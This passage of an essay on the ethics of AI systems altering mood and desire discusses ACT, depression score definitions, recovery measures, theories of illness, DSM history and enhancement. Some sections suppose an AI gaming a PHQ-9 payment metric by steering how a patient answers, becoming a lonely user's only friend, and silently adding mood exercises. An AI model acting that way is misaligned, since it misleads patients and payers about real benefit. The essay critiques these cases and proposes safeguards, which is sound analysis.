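A study that followed adults from age 20 to 40 found 23 people with "pure" hypomania, who had never had another mood disorder. According to NEJM Clinician, they had spells of at least a day when they were more active, tired less easily and needed less sleep, and these spells had caused problems or drawn comments from others. They took more risks than the comparison group and could be irritable, but they also earned more, were more often married, and felt hardly any distress from their symptoms.

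The group had only 23 people, and the researchers could call their hypomania "pure" only because depression hadn't followed. When they were 20, nobody could have been sure that it wouldn't. In a study of young people with a high family risk of bipolar disorder, those with significant hypomanic symptoms were about five times as likely as the others to develop recurrent major depression. So for a young woman with such a family history, the risk of harm is still a reason to keep an eye on her sleep and mood. It is a much weaker reason to give her lithium, which has harms of its own.

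Impaired judgement is also a weak reason to treat hypomania, which by definition doesn't seriously disrupt a person's life. Someone with hypomania may be overconfident for a few days, but so are many people who have just fallen in love. Between episodes, when her mood is steadier, a doctor can ask what she thinks of them. If she says that she likes her good weeks and her family agrees that they do no damage, there is little reason to treat her.

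The philosopher David Pearce, who hopes to abolish suffering through biotechnology, would go further. In a passage quoted in IEET's *Hypomania and the Hedonistic Imperative*, he complains that medication lowers elevated mood to a duller level that we call normal. He predicts that genetically improved descendants would regard all of us as chronically unwell. The London patients who ended up back in hospital are a good reason to treat ordinary mania. But Pearce's complaint is fair in the case of the woman with the good weeks, whom a doctor would be treating only for being happier than average.

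None of the three grounds is an objection to pleasure itself. They would have justified taking the dial away from Portenoy's patient, who neglected her family and begged for limits, but not taking an implant from someone who was calmly blissful all day, reasoned well, harmed nobody and had asked for it in advance. Gruber's point about context does count against that implant, because its owner would feel just as blissful at her brother's funeral. Psychiatrists use this kind of mismatch between mood and situation to recognise mania, but they rarely treat anyone for it alone.

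## Must treatment aim at making people feel better?

A manic patient may feel wonderful and still need treatment. Some therapists don't try to improve how their patients feel, even when those patients feel terrible. The best-known such therapy is acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which the American psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues have been developing since the 1980s. If ACT works, an AI could obey the aim rule, which says not to treat pleasant feeling as the goal in itself, and still help people who are ill.

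### Why fighting a feeling can make it worse

Hayes, Luoma and colleagues (2006), in *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy*, trace much psychological trouble to experiential avoidance, which means trying to get rid of unpleasant feelings, thoughts or memories even when the effort does harm. For example, a shy man who skips every party for ten years to avoid feeling anxious may lose most of his friends.

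Avoiding a feeling also tends to make it more important. People on guard against a feeling notice it more, and each precaution reminds them of what they fear. Hayes and colleagues think our culture makes this worse by encouraging people to feel good and avoid pain. They object that pursuing good feelings often backfires, whereas Yudkowsky rejected happiness as the only goal because he valued other things too.

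They describe some experiments that support this. In one, 32 students put a hand in very cold water. Some had first spent 90 minutes learning to accept pain, while others had learned standard CBT methods of managing it or had only discussed it. The groups reported about the same amount of pain, but those who had learned to accept it kept their hands in longer. In another, 60 people with panic disorder listened to a ten-minute recording and then breathed air with extra carbon dioxide, which can bring on sensations like those of a panic attack. Those whose recording encouraged acceptance were less anxious, and more willing to repeat the experiment, than those advised to suppress their feelings or distract themselves.

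So accepting a feeling sometimes reduces it and sometimes just makes it easier to bear. But these experiments were brief, and keeping a hand in cold water has little value in itself.

### Learning to travel while afraid

Suppose a woman called Ruth had a panic attack on a train three years ago. Her heart raced and she was sure she was dying. Since then she has given up trains, then buses, then driving on motorways. She hardly ever panics now, so anyone who only counted panic attacks would think she was doing well. But she has not visited her sister, who lives two hours away, and she missed her niece's wedding.

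Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is meant to increase psychological flexibility, which is roughly the ability to notice what is happening and then carry on or change course, whichever serves one's values. Hayes and colleagues divide psychological flexibility into six processes.

| Process | What it means | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Letting a feeling be there without needlessly trying to change it | Lets her heart race without checking her pulse |
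| Defusion | Noticing a thought as a thought, so that it has less hold | Says to herself, "I'm having the thought that I'm going to die" |
| Being present | Paying attention to what is happening now, without judging it | Notices the tightness in her chest and the fields going past |
| Self as context | Seeing oneself as the person who has the experiences, not as the experiences | Stops thinking of herself as "an agoraphobic" |
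| Values | Choosing directions that matter | Decides she wants to be a sister who turns up |
| Committed action | Taking steps in those directions and sticking to them | Travels one stop, then four, then all the way |

A CBT therapist might well put Ruth on the same train, but to test her prediction that she will die. Her ACT therapist wants her to visit her sister, and would count the journey as a success if she got there, even if she was frightened for the whole two hours, but would not count staying at home calm as a success.

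Her fear will probably fade if she keeps travelling. But if she travels in order to make it fade, she may spend the journey checking whether it has, and then she is fighting her fear again.

Therapists have published real cases with similar problems. Zaldívar and Hernández (2001), in *Terapia de Aceptación y Compromiso*, describe 26 sessions with a 30-year-old woman whose panic and agoraphobia began during pregnancy. *Aplicación de la terapia de aceptación y compromiso a un caso* reports that a boy's panic attacks and agoraphobia improved significantly after nine sessions. Single cases can't show that the therapy caused the improvement.

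### Does ACT work?

In 2006 Hayes and colleagues thought there were too few good trials to say that ACT was generally better than other active treatments. Researchers have run many more since. *The Efficacy of Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Transitional-Age Youth* (Keulen, Deković and colleagues, 2025) combined 65 studies with 5,283 people aged 15 to 25 and found a moderate effect. *Effect of acceptance and commitment therapy for depressive disorders* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 studies with 962 patients and found that ACT reduced depressive symptoms. *Validation of the Italian Multidimensional Psychological Flexibility Inventory Short Form (MPFI-24)* cites a meta-analysis of meta-analyses that found ACT works for a broad range of mental health problems. These results don't show that ACT works better than CBT.

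Symptom scores are an odd way to judge ACT, since its therapists say that reducing symptoms isn't the point. If Ruth visits her sister every month, frightened each time, her treatment would look like a failure on a scale that measured only fear. But symptom scores let researchers compare ACT with other treatments. Also, if fighting a feeling makes it worse, people who stop fighting it should often feel better, so their scores should often improve. Keulen and colleagues also looked at wellbeing, coping and psychological flexibility, which are closer to ACT's aims.

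Flexibility is also difficult to measure. The usual questionnaire, the AAQ-II, asks people to rate seven statements from 1 (never true) to 7 (always true). One is "I'm afraid of my feelings". Another, which *The Roles of Psychological Inflexibility and Mindful Awareness on Distress* gives as an example, is that painful memories make it hard to live a life one would value. Someone who is simply very unhappy would probably agree with both.

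*What are we really measuring?* says that scores on the AAQ-II, a questionnaire meant to measure psychological inflexibility, are closely related to people's reports of distress but only modestly related to how much they avoid things. *Racial and Gender Differences in Mindfulness, Engaged Living, and Psychological Inflexibility* mentions evidence that the scores may reflect general distress or neuroticism (a lasting tendency to feel bad) more than inflexibility. Hayes and colleagues were pleased that earlier versions of the questionnaire had a correlation of −0.50 with depression scores. But if the questionnaire partly measures distress, a strong correlation is expected and is little evidence that flexibility protects people from depression.

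The best evidence on the other side comes from a call centre, where more psychologically flexible workers made fewer computer errors over the following year. Error counts don't rely on workers' descriptions of their feelings. Flexibility also predicted mental health a year later, even after the researchers allowed for people's general tendency to feel bad. But this is one study, and it used an older version of the questionnaire.

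### Which rules does ACT meet?

The aim rule clearly permits ACT, but it could be too strict about other treatments, such as pain relief for a dying man. If it allowed relief and forbade only the pursuit of pleasure, it would fail to protect people against numbness, just as the narrowed route rule does.

The reasons rule is harder to reconcile with ACT. When Tom thinks he is worthless, his CBT therapist looks at the evidence with him. An ACT therapist might have him say the word "worthless" aloud, quickly, until it is only a noise. Hayes and colleagues cite a study in which eight people used this technique on painful thoughts about themselves, without being given any evidence that the thoughts were false. It made the thoughts less upsetting and less believable than distraction or turning their attention to pleasanter thoughts did.

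An ACT therapist could say that patients hear the reasons for the exercise first, but in an experiment with 28 people the reasons alone don't seem to have been enough. Two groups heard the same case for accepting pain. One then practised acceptance and defusion, the other practised controlling pain, and only the first group could bear more pain afterwards. A strict reasons rule would therefore permit the explanation but forbid the practice that seems to have worked.

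Defusion would also work on thoughts that ought to trouble someone. If a father rightly thinks "I've neglected my children" and repeats it fast enough, it will start to sound like noise too. The truth rule doesn't prevent this, because he hasn't acquired a false belief but only come to hold a true one less firmly.

ACT therapists judge a thought by its workability, meaning whether acting on it serves the person's chosen values, rather than by whether it is true. If the father wants to be close to his children, his therapist should encourage him to act on the thought and ring them. This is good advice for him, but a man who has stopped caring about his children could use defusion to feel better about that, and a therapist who judges by workability would have little reason to object.

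On the other hand, ACT doesn't require disputing thoughts, which is useful when they are reasonable. *What helps distressed Australian adolescents impacted by cancer?* describes ACT as particularly promising for people affected by cancer for this reason. A sixteen-year-old girl who thinks her cancer may come back isn't making a mistake, and no honest therapist could argue her out of it, but ACT can help her go to school anyway.

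### Does acceptance reconcile people to bad circumstances?

The man with the bullying boss might go to an ACT therapist instead of taking a drug. If he learns to accept the dread he feels every Sunday evening, he may stay in the job as long as he would have on the drug. His employer might pay for the sessions, since they would cost less than dealing with the boss.

ACT therapists reply that people should accept their feelings, not their circumstances. *Measurement of pain-related experiential avoidance* makes this point about chronic pain, where acceptance means being able to pursue one's own goals in spite of the pain, not simply putting up with it. The man may have stayed in his job because he is afraid of confronting his boss or going to interviews, and once he can bear that fear, he can do both.

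Hayes and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 90 workers to nine hours of ACT, nine hours of training in removing sources of stress at work, or a waiting list. Three months later, the ACT group had better mental health than either of the others. Both trained groups had also made more changes at work to reduce stress, so learning acceptance had not made the ACT group passive.

This is encouraging, but the trial doesn't show whether ACT would help anyone leave a job they ought to leave. Greater flexibility accounted for the improvement in mental health but not for the changes at work, so it is unclear which part of ACT led to the changes at work.

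The reply also depends on people having values that would lead them out of a bad situation. A woman who has heard all her life that good wives don't complain might name loyalty as her most important value and accept a miserable marriage for its sake. ACT therapists try to get people to choose values for themselves rather than to please others or avoid discomfort. But someone has to judge whether she chose loyalty for herself, and people disagree about such judgments.

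Finally, the reply applies only to the whole therapy. An app could teach people to notice their breathing and let their thoughts go by, but leave out the values and the action. Many of its users would probably feel less distressed, including the man with the boss. If the app's maker looked only at distress scores, it would have no reason to add the parts that might get him out of the job.

### What a depression score measures

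The PHQ-9 scores the answer "not at all" as 0, "several days" as 1, "more than half the days" as 2 and "nearly every day" as 3. As in the antidepressant trials, a drop of at least half in the total score usually counts as a response, and a total below 5 counts as remission.

These definitions can give strange results. A woman whose score falls from 24 to 12 counts as having responded, though 12 still suggests depression. A man who goes from 11 to 6 doesn't count, even though his score no longer suggests depression. Someone can also be in remission while having little interest in anything nearly every day, because that symptom adds only 3 points.

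*How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?* (Zimmerman, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2006) explains why researchers wanted definitions like these. A review of 78 studies of depression had found 28 different terms for how patients fared. A 1988 conference defined full remission as having no more than minimal symptoms, meaning a score of 7 or less on the 17-question Hamilton scale. The definition is useful because patients who reach remission are less likely to relapse than those who improve without reaching it.

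Zimmerman's team asked 535 Rhode Island outpatients in treatment for depression to rate how important 16 statements were to their idea of remission. The patients most often rated positive mental health, such as optimism and self-confidence, as very important. Being their usual self again ranked second and functioning as they usually did ranked third, with the absence of symptoms close behind.

The patients weren't very selective, since on average they rated about 11 of the 16 statements as very important. When they had to choose just one, more than a tenth chose each of these four: positive mental health, being their usual self, a general sense of wellbeing, and having no symptoms. Most had private insurance, so poorer patients might have answered differently.

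According to *Broader conceptualization of remission assessed by the remission from depression questionnaire*, Zimmerman's group later found that about half of the patients whose Hamilton scores put them in remission did not consider themselves in remission. Doctors and patients may also differ on which outcomes matter. In *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression*, all seven clinicians emphasised reducing symptoms, which wasn't an obvious theme among the 11 patients. Both groups talked about relationships, quality of life and achieving personal goals.

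These findings only partly support ACT. Patients want more than the absence of symptoms, but much of what they want is to feel good. An AI that told them they were wrong to want to feel good would be imposing a theory on them.

### Recovery without cure

People with severe mental illness have long argued that they can get their lives back while still having symptoms. Anthony (1993), in *Recovery from Mental Illness*, made this idea a goal for mental health services. He ran a psychiatric rehabilitation centre at Boston University when many patients who had left the state hospitals needed homes, jobs and friends as well as treatment. He compared people with severe mental illness to someone with paraplegia, who can recover even though the spinal cord has not.

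Anthony defined recovery as a personal process of changing one's attitudes, goals and roles, and a way of living "a satisfying, hopeful, and contributing life" despite the limits of illness. By this definition, a man who still hears voices occasionally could be well on the way to recovery if he has a job and people he trusts. If his symptoms went away, he could still have to recover from the stigma of his diagnosis or from years without work. Anthony admitted that nobody had yet researched the process, and he thought no single measure could capture it.

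Leamy, Bird and colleagues (2011), in *Conceptual framework for personal recovery in mental health*, later looked for what published accounts of recovery have in common. They found 87 distinct studies and grouped the themes under five headings, whose initials spell CHIME:

- Connectedness, such as friends, support groups and being part of a community (75 studies)
- Hope and optimism about the future (69)
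- Identity, which includes rebuilding a positive sense of oneself (65)
- Meaning in life (59)
- Empowerment, mainly having responsibility for one's life and control over it (79)

These numbers show how often researchers mentioned each theme, not how much patients care about it. Leamy and colleagues also left out studies that defined recovery only as a return to normal, so their review can't show that CHIME matters more to patients than relief from symptoms. Most of the papers came from the United States and Britain. Studies of people from ethnic minorities gave more weight to spirituality and stigma, and some described recovery as something a community does together.

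The distinction between symptoms and recovery matters because people with milder symptoms do not always have better lives. In *The Relationship Between Clinical and Personal Recovery in Patients With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*, Van Eck and colleagues (2018) combined studies that had measured both. People with more severe symptoms tended to have less personal recovery, but the correlation was only −0.21, which means that differences in symptoms accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences in recovery. For mood symptoms, such as depression, the correlation was −0.34, or about 12 per cent.

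The relationship is therefore real but weak. The patients in these studies had schizophrenia or similar disorders, and their mood mattered more than their hallucinations and delusions, so the relationship may be stronger in people whose main problem is depression. Inaccurate questionnaires also make correlations look weaker than they are. But someone who knew only a patient's symptom score would know little about how that patient's life was going.

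### Lowering a score without helping

Suppose a health service pays a company for every patient whose PHQ-9 score falls by half while they use its AI. The easiest way to earn the money is to choose patients who are likely to improve whatever the AI does. Many patients would, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and depression often lifts by itself.

The AI could also influence a patient's answers. Suppose a woman scores 12: 3 for sleep, 2 each for tiredness, low mood and lost interest, and 1 each for appetite, concentration and feeling like a failure. The AI suggests she ask her doctor for sleeping pills, which lower her sleep score to 0 and her tiredness score to 1. It also tells her that most people have a bad hour now and then, and that she needn't count a day as bad unless all of it was. Her scores for low mood and lost interest both fall from 2 to 1.

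Her total is now 6, so she counts as having responded and the company gets paid. She does sleep better, which is worth something, but she feels no happier than before and still doesn't see her friends. Nobody has told her anything clearly false. This could happen without anyone at the company planning it. If its engineers trained the AI to lower scores, the training would reinforce any remarks that lowered them.

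The aim rule would not stop this AI, because its goal is a number rather than a pleasant feeling. Having someone else question the patients would help, because otherwise the AI would be judging its own treatment. A randomly chosen comparison group would show how many patients would have got better anyway. Neither safeguard would reveal that a drug had lowered someone's score partly by dulling all their feelings.

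### Are recovery measures harder to game?

A questionnaire about recovery has some of the same weaknesses. The AI could raise a lonely man's score for connectedness by becoming his only friend, and his score for hope by telling him everything will work out. Someone in a manic episode would probably score high on hope, meaning and empowerment without any help.

Events in a person's life are harder to fake. Ruth's sister, for example, will know whether Ruth has visited her. To bring about a visit, the AI would have to do something useful, or at least get Ruth to travel. But because each visit counts as a success, the AI could still harm Ruth by pushing her to travel when she is exhausted or has quarrelled with her sister.

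A fixed list of achievements would also suit some people badly. Counting jobs would penalise a woman who has decided to look after her father and reward the man who stays with his bullying boss. Anthony saw recovery as unique to each person, which suggests that patients should choose their own goals. But an AI whose makers earn money for every goal its users reach might steer them towards easy ones, which for Ruth could be walking to the corner shop.

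No measure solves all these problems, though some precautions would make cheating harder. Ruth could choose her goals before treatment with someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result, and change them if her life changed. A year after treatment ended, the same person could ask her, and her sister if Ruth agreed, how things were going. Keeping the symptom score would also be sensible, because a woman who makes every journey but feels worse each month still needs help.

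## Does being ill mark the limit of permissible mood change?

Few people would object to an AI that helped Ruth with the panic attacks that kept her away from her sister. Suppose the sister has never been ill but would like to be more cheerful. The illness rule allows changes to mood or desire only to treat an illness, so the AI could help Ruth but not her sister. That makes sense only if an AI could tell where illness begins, and if that boundary matters as much as the rule implies.

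### Three accounts of illness

*Defining Dysfunction* (Schwartz 2007) describes a 70-year-old man, Mr Smith. The average heart pumps out about 60 per cent of its blood at each beat. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's heart pumped out about 50 per cent, which is still in the normal range, and he did well. A few years later the figure fell to 20 per cent, he became short of breath, and his doctors diagnosed heart failure. Philosophers agree that he is now ill but disagree about why.

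Christopher Boorse defines a disease, roughly, as a state in which some part of the body or mind functions much less efficiently than is typical for people of the same age and sex. A part's function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. Boorse intends the definition to rest on biology and statistics, with no judgement about what is good for anyone. On this definition, flat feet are a dysfunction even if they save a man's life by keeping him out of the army.

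Jerome Wakefield adds a value judgement by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from an internal mechanism failing to do what natural selection shaped it to do. A widower may be wretched without having a disorder, because the mechanism presumably evolved to produce sadness after a loss. *What are Mental Disorders?*, an article on culture and Wakefield's theory, notes that how much suffering people consider excessive varies between eras and cultures.

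The part of Wakefield's account that is meant to be factual also has a problem. Schwartz imagines five inherited variants of a trait, each of which leaves its owners with more offspring than the one before. Natural selection favours the later variants over the earlier ones, but nothing in that process determines which variants are dysfunctions.

The third account, called welfarist, does not rely on normality. In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) define a disability as any stable feature of a person's body or mind that significantly lowers their wellbeing in their circumstances, excluding harm from other people's prejudice. Illness is one kind of disability, and everyone has some disability. Poor impulse control may well be a worse one than a missing arm. On this view, the distinction between treatment and enhancement has no moral weight in itself. Savulescu writes in *Genetic Interventions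 and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, "We want to be happy people, not just healthy people."

The usual argument for this view compares two short boys, a case that *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) also discusses. One is short because of a hormone disorder and the other because of his genes, and other children bully both. Giving growth hormone to the first counts as treatment and giving it to the second counts as enhancement, though each boy has the same reason to want it. Azevedo (2016) defends the distinction and thinks we can support wellbeing without giving it up. The distinction is useful in practice because a health service with limited money has to put some claims first. That is a reason to ration growth hormone, but a much weaker reason for an AI to refuse Ruth's sister advice that costs almost nothing to give.

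None of the three accounts supports the illness rule. Boorse and Wakefield both deny that calling something a disease settles whether to treat it, and think it may be best to treat some conditions that aren't diseases and leave some diseases untreated. Doctors already treat people who aren't ill, as when they prescribe contraceptives to healthy women or relieve the pain of normal childbirth.

The welfarist account doesn't give a better limit. Almost everyone has some trait that makes them less happy than they could be, so an AI that used the account would have some reason to change almost anyone. Savulescu and Kahane say that such reasons can be outweighed, and that whether to change the person or their surroundings depends on considerations such as cost, safety and justice. The man with the bullying boss might count as disabled by his sensitivity, but a new job could help him more than becoming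 less sensitive. To choose between them, the AI would need a theory of wellbeing, and Hirsch complains that defenders of the welfarist account have never properly given one.

### What happens near the cut-off

Boorse admits that the exact line between normal and abnormal is arbitrary. Statisticians often treat the middle 95 per cent of a population as normal, but he sees no reason to adopt that figure for disease.

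Suppose the designer of an AI defines a mood disorder as scoring in the lowest 5 per cent on a mood questionnaire. Scores run from 0 to 100 and follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, so the cut-off is about 40. Anna scores 39, at the 4th percentile, and Beth scores 41, at the 6th. The AI may help Anna but must refuse Beth, although a bad night's sleep could have reversed their positions. If the help raises Anna's score by ten points, she finishes on 49, eight points above Beth. Beth also has a good reason to give slightly gloomier answers next time.

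Any cut-off, such as the voting age, has cases like this. Doctors reduce the problem by offering milder help to mildly ill people, and an AI could do the same. A rule that ranks people against each other is harder to repair, because 5 per cent of the population will always be in the lowest 5 per cent, however good everyone's mood is. If the AI helps all of them and the designer recalculates the cut-off a year later, some people will newly count as ill even though they feel no worse.

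A statistical cut-off counts too few people as ill when misery is widespread. If an earthquake leaves a fifth of a town too depressed to work, and only the lowest 5 per cent of the town count as ill, three quarters of those depressed people don't. Schwartz calls this the problem of common disease. One real example is dementia of the Alzheimer's type, which affects about 16 per cent of people over 85. Nobody would say that people with milder cases are healthy because there are so many of them.

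Schwartz's solution is to consider the consequences as well as the numbers. The more a low level of functioning interferes with what people can normally do, the further up the scale the line should go. This would count the earthquake victims as ill, but it would count nobody as ill in a population where even the lowest scorers were getting on with their lives. Schwartz offers no formula for placing the line, however, and *Current dilemmas in defining the boundaries of disease*, a critique of Boorse's theory, holds that no value-free method exists. Hirsch also notes that there is no clear biological marker of where depression begins.

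### How psychiatrists have moved the line

An AI's designers would probably avoid these arguments by using an official list of disorders, such as American psychiatry's DSM, but such lists change. European AI law also makes exceptions for medical purposes, so what counts as medical can matter outside the clinic.

The first DSM, in 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, called it a sexual deviation. According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), psychiatrists had based their view largely on their own patients, and some theories relied on prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until gay activists disrupted their annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

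The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer then compared homosexuality with the other diagnoses in the manual. Almost all the others regularly caused distress or impaired functioning, but homosexuality in itself did not. The American Psychiatric Association's trustees removed homosexuality from the manual in December 1973. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, in which 58 per cent backed the trustees.

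Until then, the illness rule would have allowed Heath's attempt to change B-19's desires. It would have allowed something similar even afterwards, because the manual gained a new diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The manual dropped the last version of that diagnosis in 1987. Savulescu and Kahane's definition works better for a man with that diagnosis, since much of his distress presumably came from prejudice.

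The illness rule refers to real illnesses, and psychiatrists were wrong before 1973 about what counted as one. But an AI has to rely on someone to tell it which illnesses are real, and in 1965 it would have relied on psychiatrists.

Grief has moved the other way. The DSM-IV diagnosed major depression in people who had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, with significant distress or impairment. It made an exception for only one circumstance, bereavement. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* explains that people who had lost someone in the past two months didn't receive the diagnosis unless their symptoms were especially severe. The DSM-5 dropped this exclusion in 2013. Supporters of the change argued that the evidence didn't justify treating bereavement as a special case. Wakefield and Michael First replied that no scientific evidence supported diagnosing depression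 after two weeks of grief. *Toward psychiatry as a 'human' science of mind* reports that Allen Frances, who had led work on the DSM-IV, thought the change confused mourning with melancholia.

There was a case for extending the exception to other losses, which would not have meant calling more people ill. A man whose wife has left him may be as sad as a widower, with as much reason, but the DSM-IV exception covered only the widower. Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz wanted psychiatrists to separate normal sadness from disorder whatever had caused the sadness, which would have meant more exceptions.

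In 2022 the DSM added prolonged grief disorder, for people whose intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, still disrupts their lives a year after the loss. The World Health Organization had added a similar diagnosis to its manual, the ICD-11, in 2018, but *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* notes that the ICD-11 requires only six months. Unlike the DSM, the ICD-11 still rules out a diagnosis of depression when bereavement better explains the episode.

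A month after her husband's death, a widow has had five symptoms of depression for two weeks. An AI that followed the American manual could treat her as depressed, while one that followed the ICD-11 might have to regard her as grieving. Eight months after the death she is no longer depressed, but she misses him so badly that she can't work. The AI that followed the ICD-11 could now treat her, but the one that followed the American manual would have to wait until a year had passed since the death.

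Doctors sometimes prescribe psychiatric drugs before making a diagnosis. Shah, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Initiation of Psychotropic Medication after Partner Bereavement*, followed 21,122 people in Britain aged 60 or over who had lost a partner and had taken no psychiatric drugs in the previous year. Within two months 9.5 per cent had a new prescription for one, and within a year 17.9 per cent did. These figures include sleeping pills and tranquillisers as well as antidepressants, and some of these people would have needed a prescription anyway.

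The paper *Prolonged grief* warns that dropping the exclusion could lead doctors to give grieving patients antidepressants too early, although the drugs haven't proved especially good at relieving prolonged grief. The illness rule doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on whether the widow is ill, not on whether the treatment suits her.

### Better than well

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who recovered from depression on Prozac, an SSRI, and then seemed to become "better than well". The best known, a woman he called Tess, grew confident and sociable in a way she had never been. Some months after stopping the drug, she told Kramer that she wasn't herself, though her depression had not come back, and he prescribed it again.

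The illness rule permits the first prescription and forbids the second. It is less clear whether it permits treatment in between, when Tess was no longer depressed but was still becoming bolder. If treatment has to stop as soon as the illness does, doctors would often have to stop too early, since many patients take antidepressants for months after recovering to prevent a relapse. If treatment can continue, the rule sets no upper limit, and an AI could go on raising the mood of anybody who had once been ill. The rule might also permit a pleasure electrode as a treatment for depression, since it would certainly relieve the patient's low mood.

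Kramer's stories come from one doctor's practice, with no comparison group, and Tess's confidence may have been partly due to her recovery or to Kramer. Langley's healthy volunteers showed no significant shift towards positive material on an SSRI, so Prozac seems unlikely to make most well people happier.

But some drug might, and the philosophers Carl Elliott and David DeGrazia disagreed about whether that would matter. Elliott worried about alienation. In a 2000 essay, he imagined an accountant in an American suburb who comes to feel that his life is empty. A psychiatrist may see a symptom, but the accountant may be right, in which case a pill would treat the wrong thing. In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation*, published the same year, DeGrazia responded to the objection that a personality produced by a drug isn't authentic. He argued that people don't have a fixed true self they must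 stay loyal to, and that someone who decides, based on her own values, to become more outgoing is creating herself, with Prozac as one of her tools.

DeGrazia seems right about Tess, who had lived both on the drug and off it and preferred being on it. Elliott's worry is more convincing when the person hasn't asked what the feeling is about. The illness rule tends to get these cases the wrong way round. If the accountant sleeps badly, loses interest in things and has three other symptoms for two weeks, he has a diagnosis, and the rule lets the AI lift his mood. Tess had no diagnosis when she got her second prescription, so the rule would have forbidden it.

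In *Normal Human Variation* (2013), Kahane and Savulescu go further than DeGrazia. They point out that natural serotonin levels differ from person to person, and that evolution favours reproduction, not happiness or virtue. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if a person's natural level were the best one, and anyone who opposes raising or lowering it needs to argue that it is already right. Leon Kass, who chaired the council behind *Beyond Therapy*, held that shame, grief and unhappiness can be fitting and useful. Kahane and Savulescu reply that, even so, it is highly unlikely that everybody has the right amount of them.

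This is a good argument against treating the normal range as sacred. It is much less useful to an AI deciding what to do for Ruth's sister, because it doesn't show in which direction her mood should change or how far. And people who suspect that their temperament isn't the best possible one may still want to decide for themselves whether to change it.

### Writing down three good things

Psychologists have also tried to make people happier without drugs. In 2005 Martin Seligman and his colleagues published a trial of exercises that volunteers did at home for a week after signing up online. In one, people wrote down three things that had gone well each day and why. In another, they wrote a letter to someone they had never properly thanked and delivered it in person. The comparison group wrote about early memories. The people who recorded three good things were happier and less depressed than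 the comparison group for up to six months. The letter had a large effect that lasted about a month.

The volunteers wanted to be happier, but later work on such exercises has been less encouraging. In 2019 White, Uttl and Holder reanalysed the studies in two earlier meta-analyses and corrected for small studies' tendency to report large effects. They found a small benefit for wellbeing, and an effect on depression that depended heavily on a few unusual studies and was mostly not statistically significant. Folk and Dunn (2023) examined the happiness strategies that the media recommend most often, including gratitude, exercise and meditation. They counted only experiments that were large enough and had been registered in advance. They found few of these, and little evidence for several popular strategies.

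So the three good things exercise may help Ruth's sister a little and is unlikely to harm her much. The illness rule forbids an AI from suggesting it, because she isn't ill. Read literally, the rule also forbids telling her a joke to cheer her up, or reminding her that she always feels better after seeing her friends. It even forbids prevention. An AI could not encourage the young woman with a family history of bipolar disorder to keep regular hours to steady her mood, because she isn't ill yet.

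The rule therefore forbids far too much, and it also permits too much, because once someone is diagnosed it allows almost any method and any amount of change. The diagnosis may also be mistaken, as it was when psychiatrists classed gay men as ill. An exception for ordinary encouragement would remove the most absurd results, but it would need a definition of "ordinary", and hours of daily encouragement from a chatbot might be no more ordinary than a drug.

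### When a school does it

Schools have given similar lessons to whole classes, whether or not the pupils were unhappy. MYRIAD, a large British trial published in 2022, randomly assigned secondary schools either to teach mindfulness (paying attention to the present moment without judging it) or to continue their usual lessons in social and emotional skills. A year later, the pupils taught mindfulness had no lower risk of depression and no better wellbeing than the others. There were some signs that the mindfulness lessons had been worse for pupils who already had mental health problems.

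WISE Teens, an Australian programme, taught teenagers skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment designed for people with severe difficulty controlling their emotions. In a trial published in 2023, pupils who took the course reported more depression and anxiety and worse relationships with their parents immediately afterwards than pupils who had their normal classes. Most of these differences had faded six months later.

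Researchers don't know why this happened. Most pupils weren't ill and so had little to gain. Lessons about distress may lead some teenagers to notice and worry about feelings that would otherwise have passed. Or the pupils may have become better at reporting what they already felt, which would make the harm look larger than it was.

The illness rule would have forbidden both programmes, and in these two cases pupils would have lost nothing. But it would forbid them for the same reason it forbids Ruth's sister's notebook, which rarely worries people who worry about the lessons. If the sister finds the exercise silly, she can stop after two nights, having lost ten minutes, whereas a fourteen-year-old can't walk out of a lesson. She also knows things about herself that the exercise's inventor doesn't, such as that lists make her anxious, and she can act on them. A school that gives everyone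 the same course will miss the few pupils it harms if it looks only at the average result.

Schools impose mathematics too, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong. Children can't yet make all their own choices, and mathematics is plainly useful to them. Savulescu, one of the strongest supporters of enhancement, thinks that choices made for a child need stronger evidence of benefit than choices people make for themselves, and that an intervention should wait until the child is old enough to decide, if it can. He also thinks the eugenics movement was wrong, apart from its bad science, because the state used coercion to impose its own vision of a healthy population. A mindfulness lesson is far less severe, but the school is still deciding how pupils should deal with their feelings, on evidence that doesn't justify much confidence.

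An AI could be on either side of this difference. A chatbot that explains the three good things exercise to a woman who asks for it is like the website that Seligman's volunteers used. One that adds a gratitude prompt to every conversation, because its makers have found that this raises average mood, is more like the school, except that its users may not realise they are being given an exercise. If it had ten million users and made one in a hundred feel worse, that would be 100,000 people, and average mood could still rise.

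## Can a person's approval tell treatment from manufactured satisfaction?

The endorsement rule permits only changes the person approves of afterwards. The makers of the gratitude chatbot could ask its users whether they were glad of the exercises, and under this rule the answers would decide whether the exercises were acceptable. The rule is appealing because it leaves the judgement to the person whose mind has changed, rather than to a psychiatrist or an engineer. But changing a person's mind can also change how they judge the result. Once Tom no longer feels worthless, he will probably say he is glad he had therapy. The owner of an implant that never switches off will also say she is glad, perhaps more enthusiastically.

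### A pill that changes what someone wants

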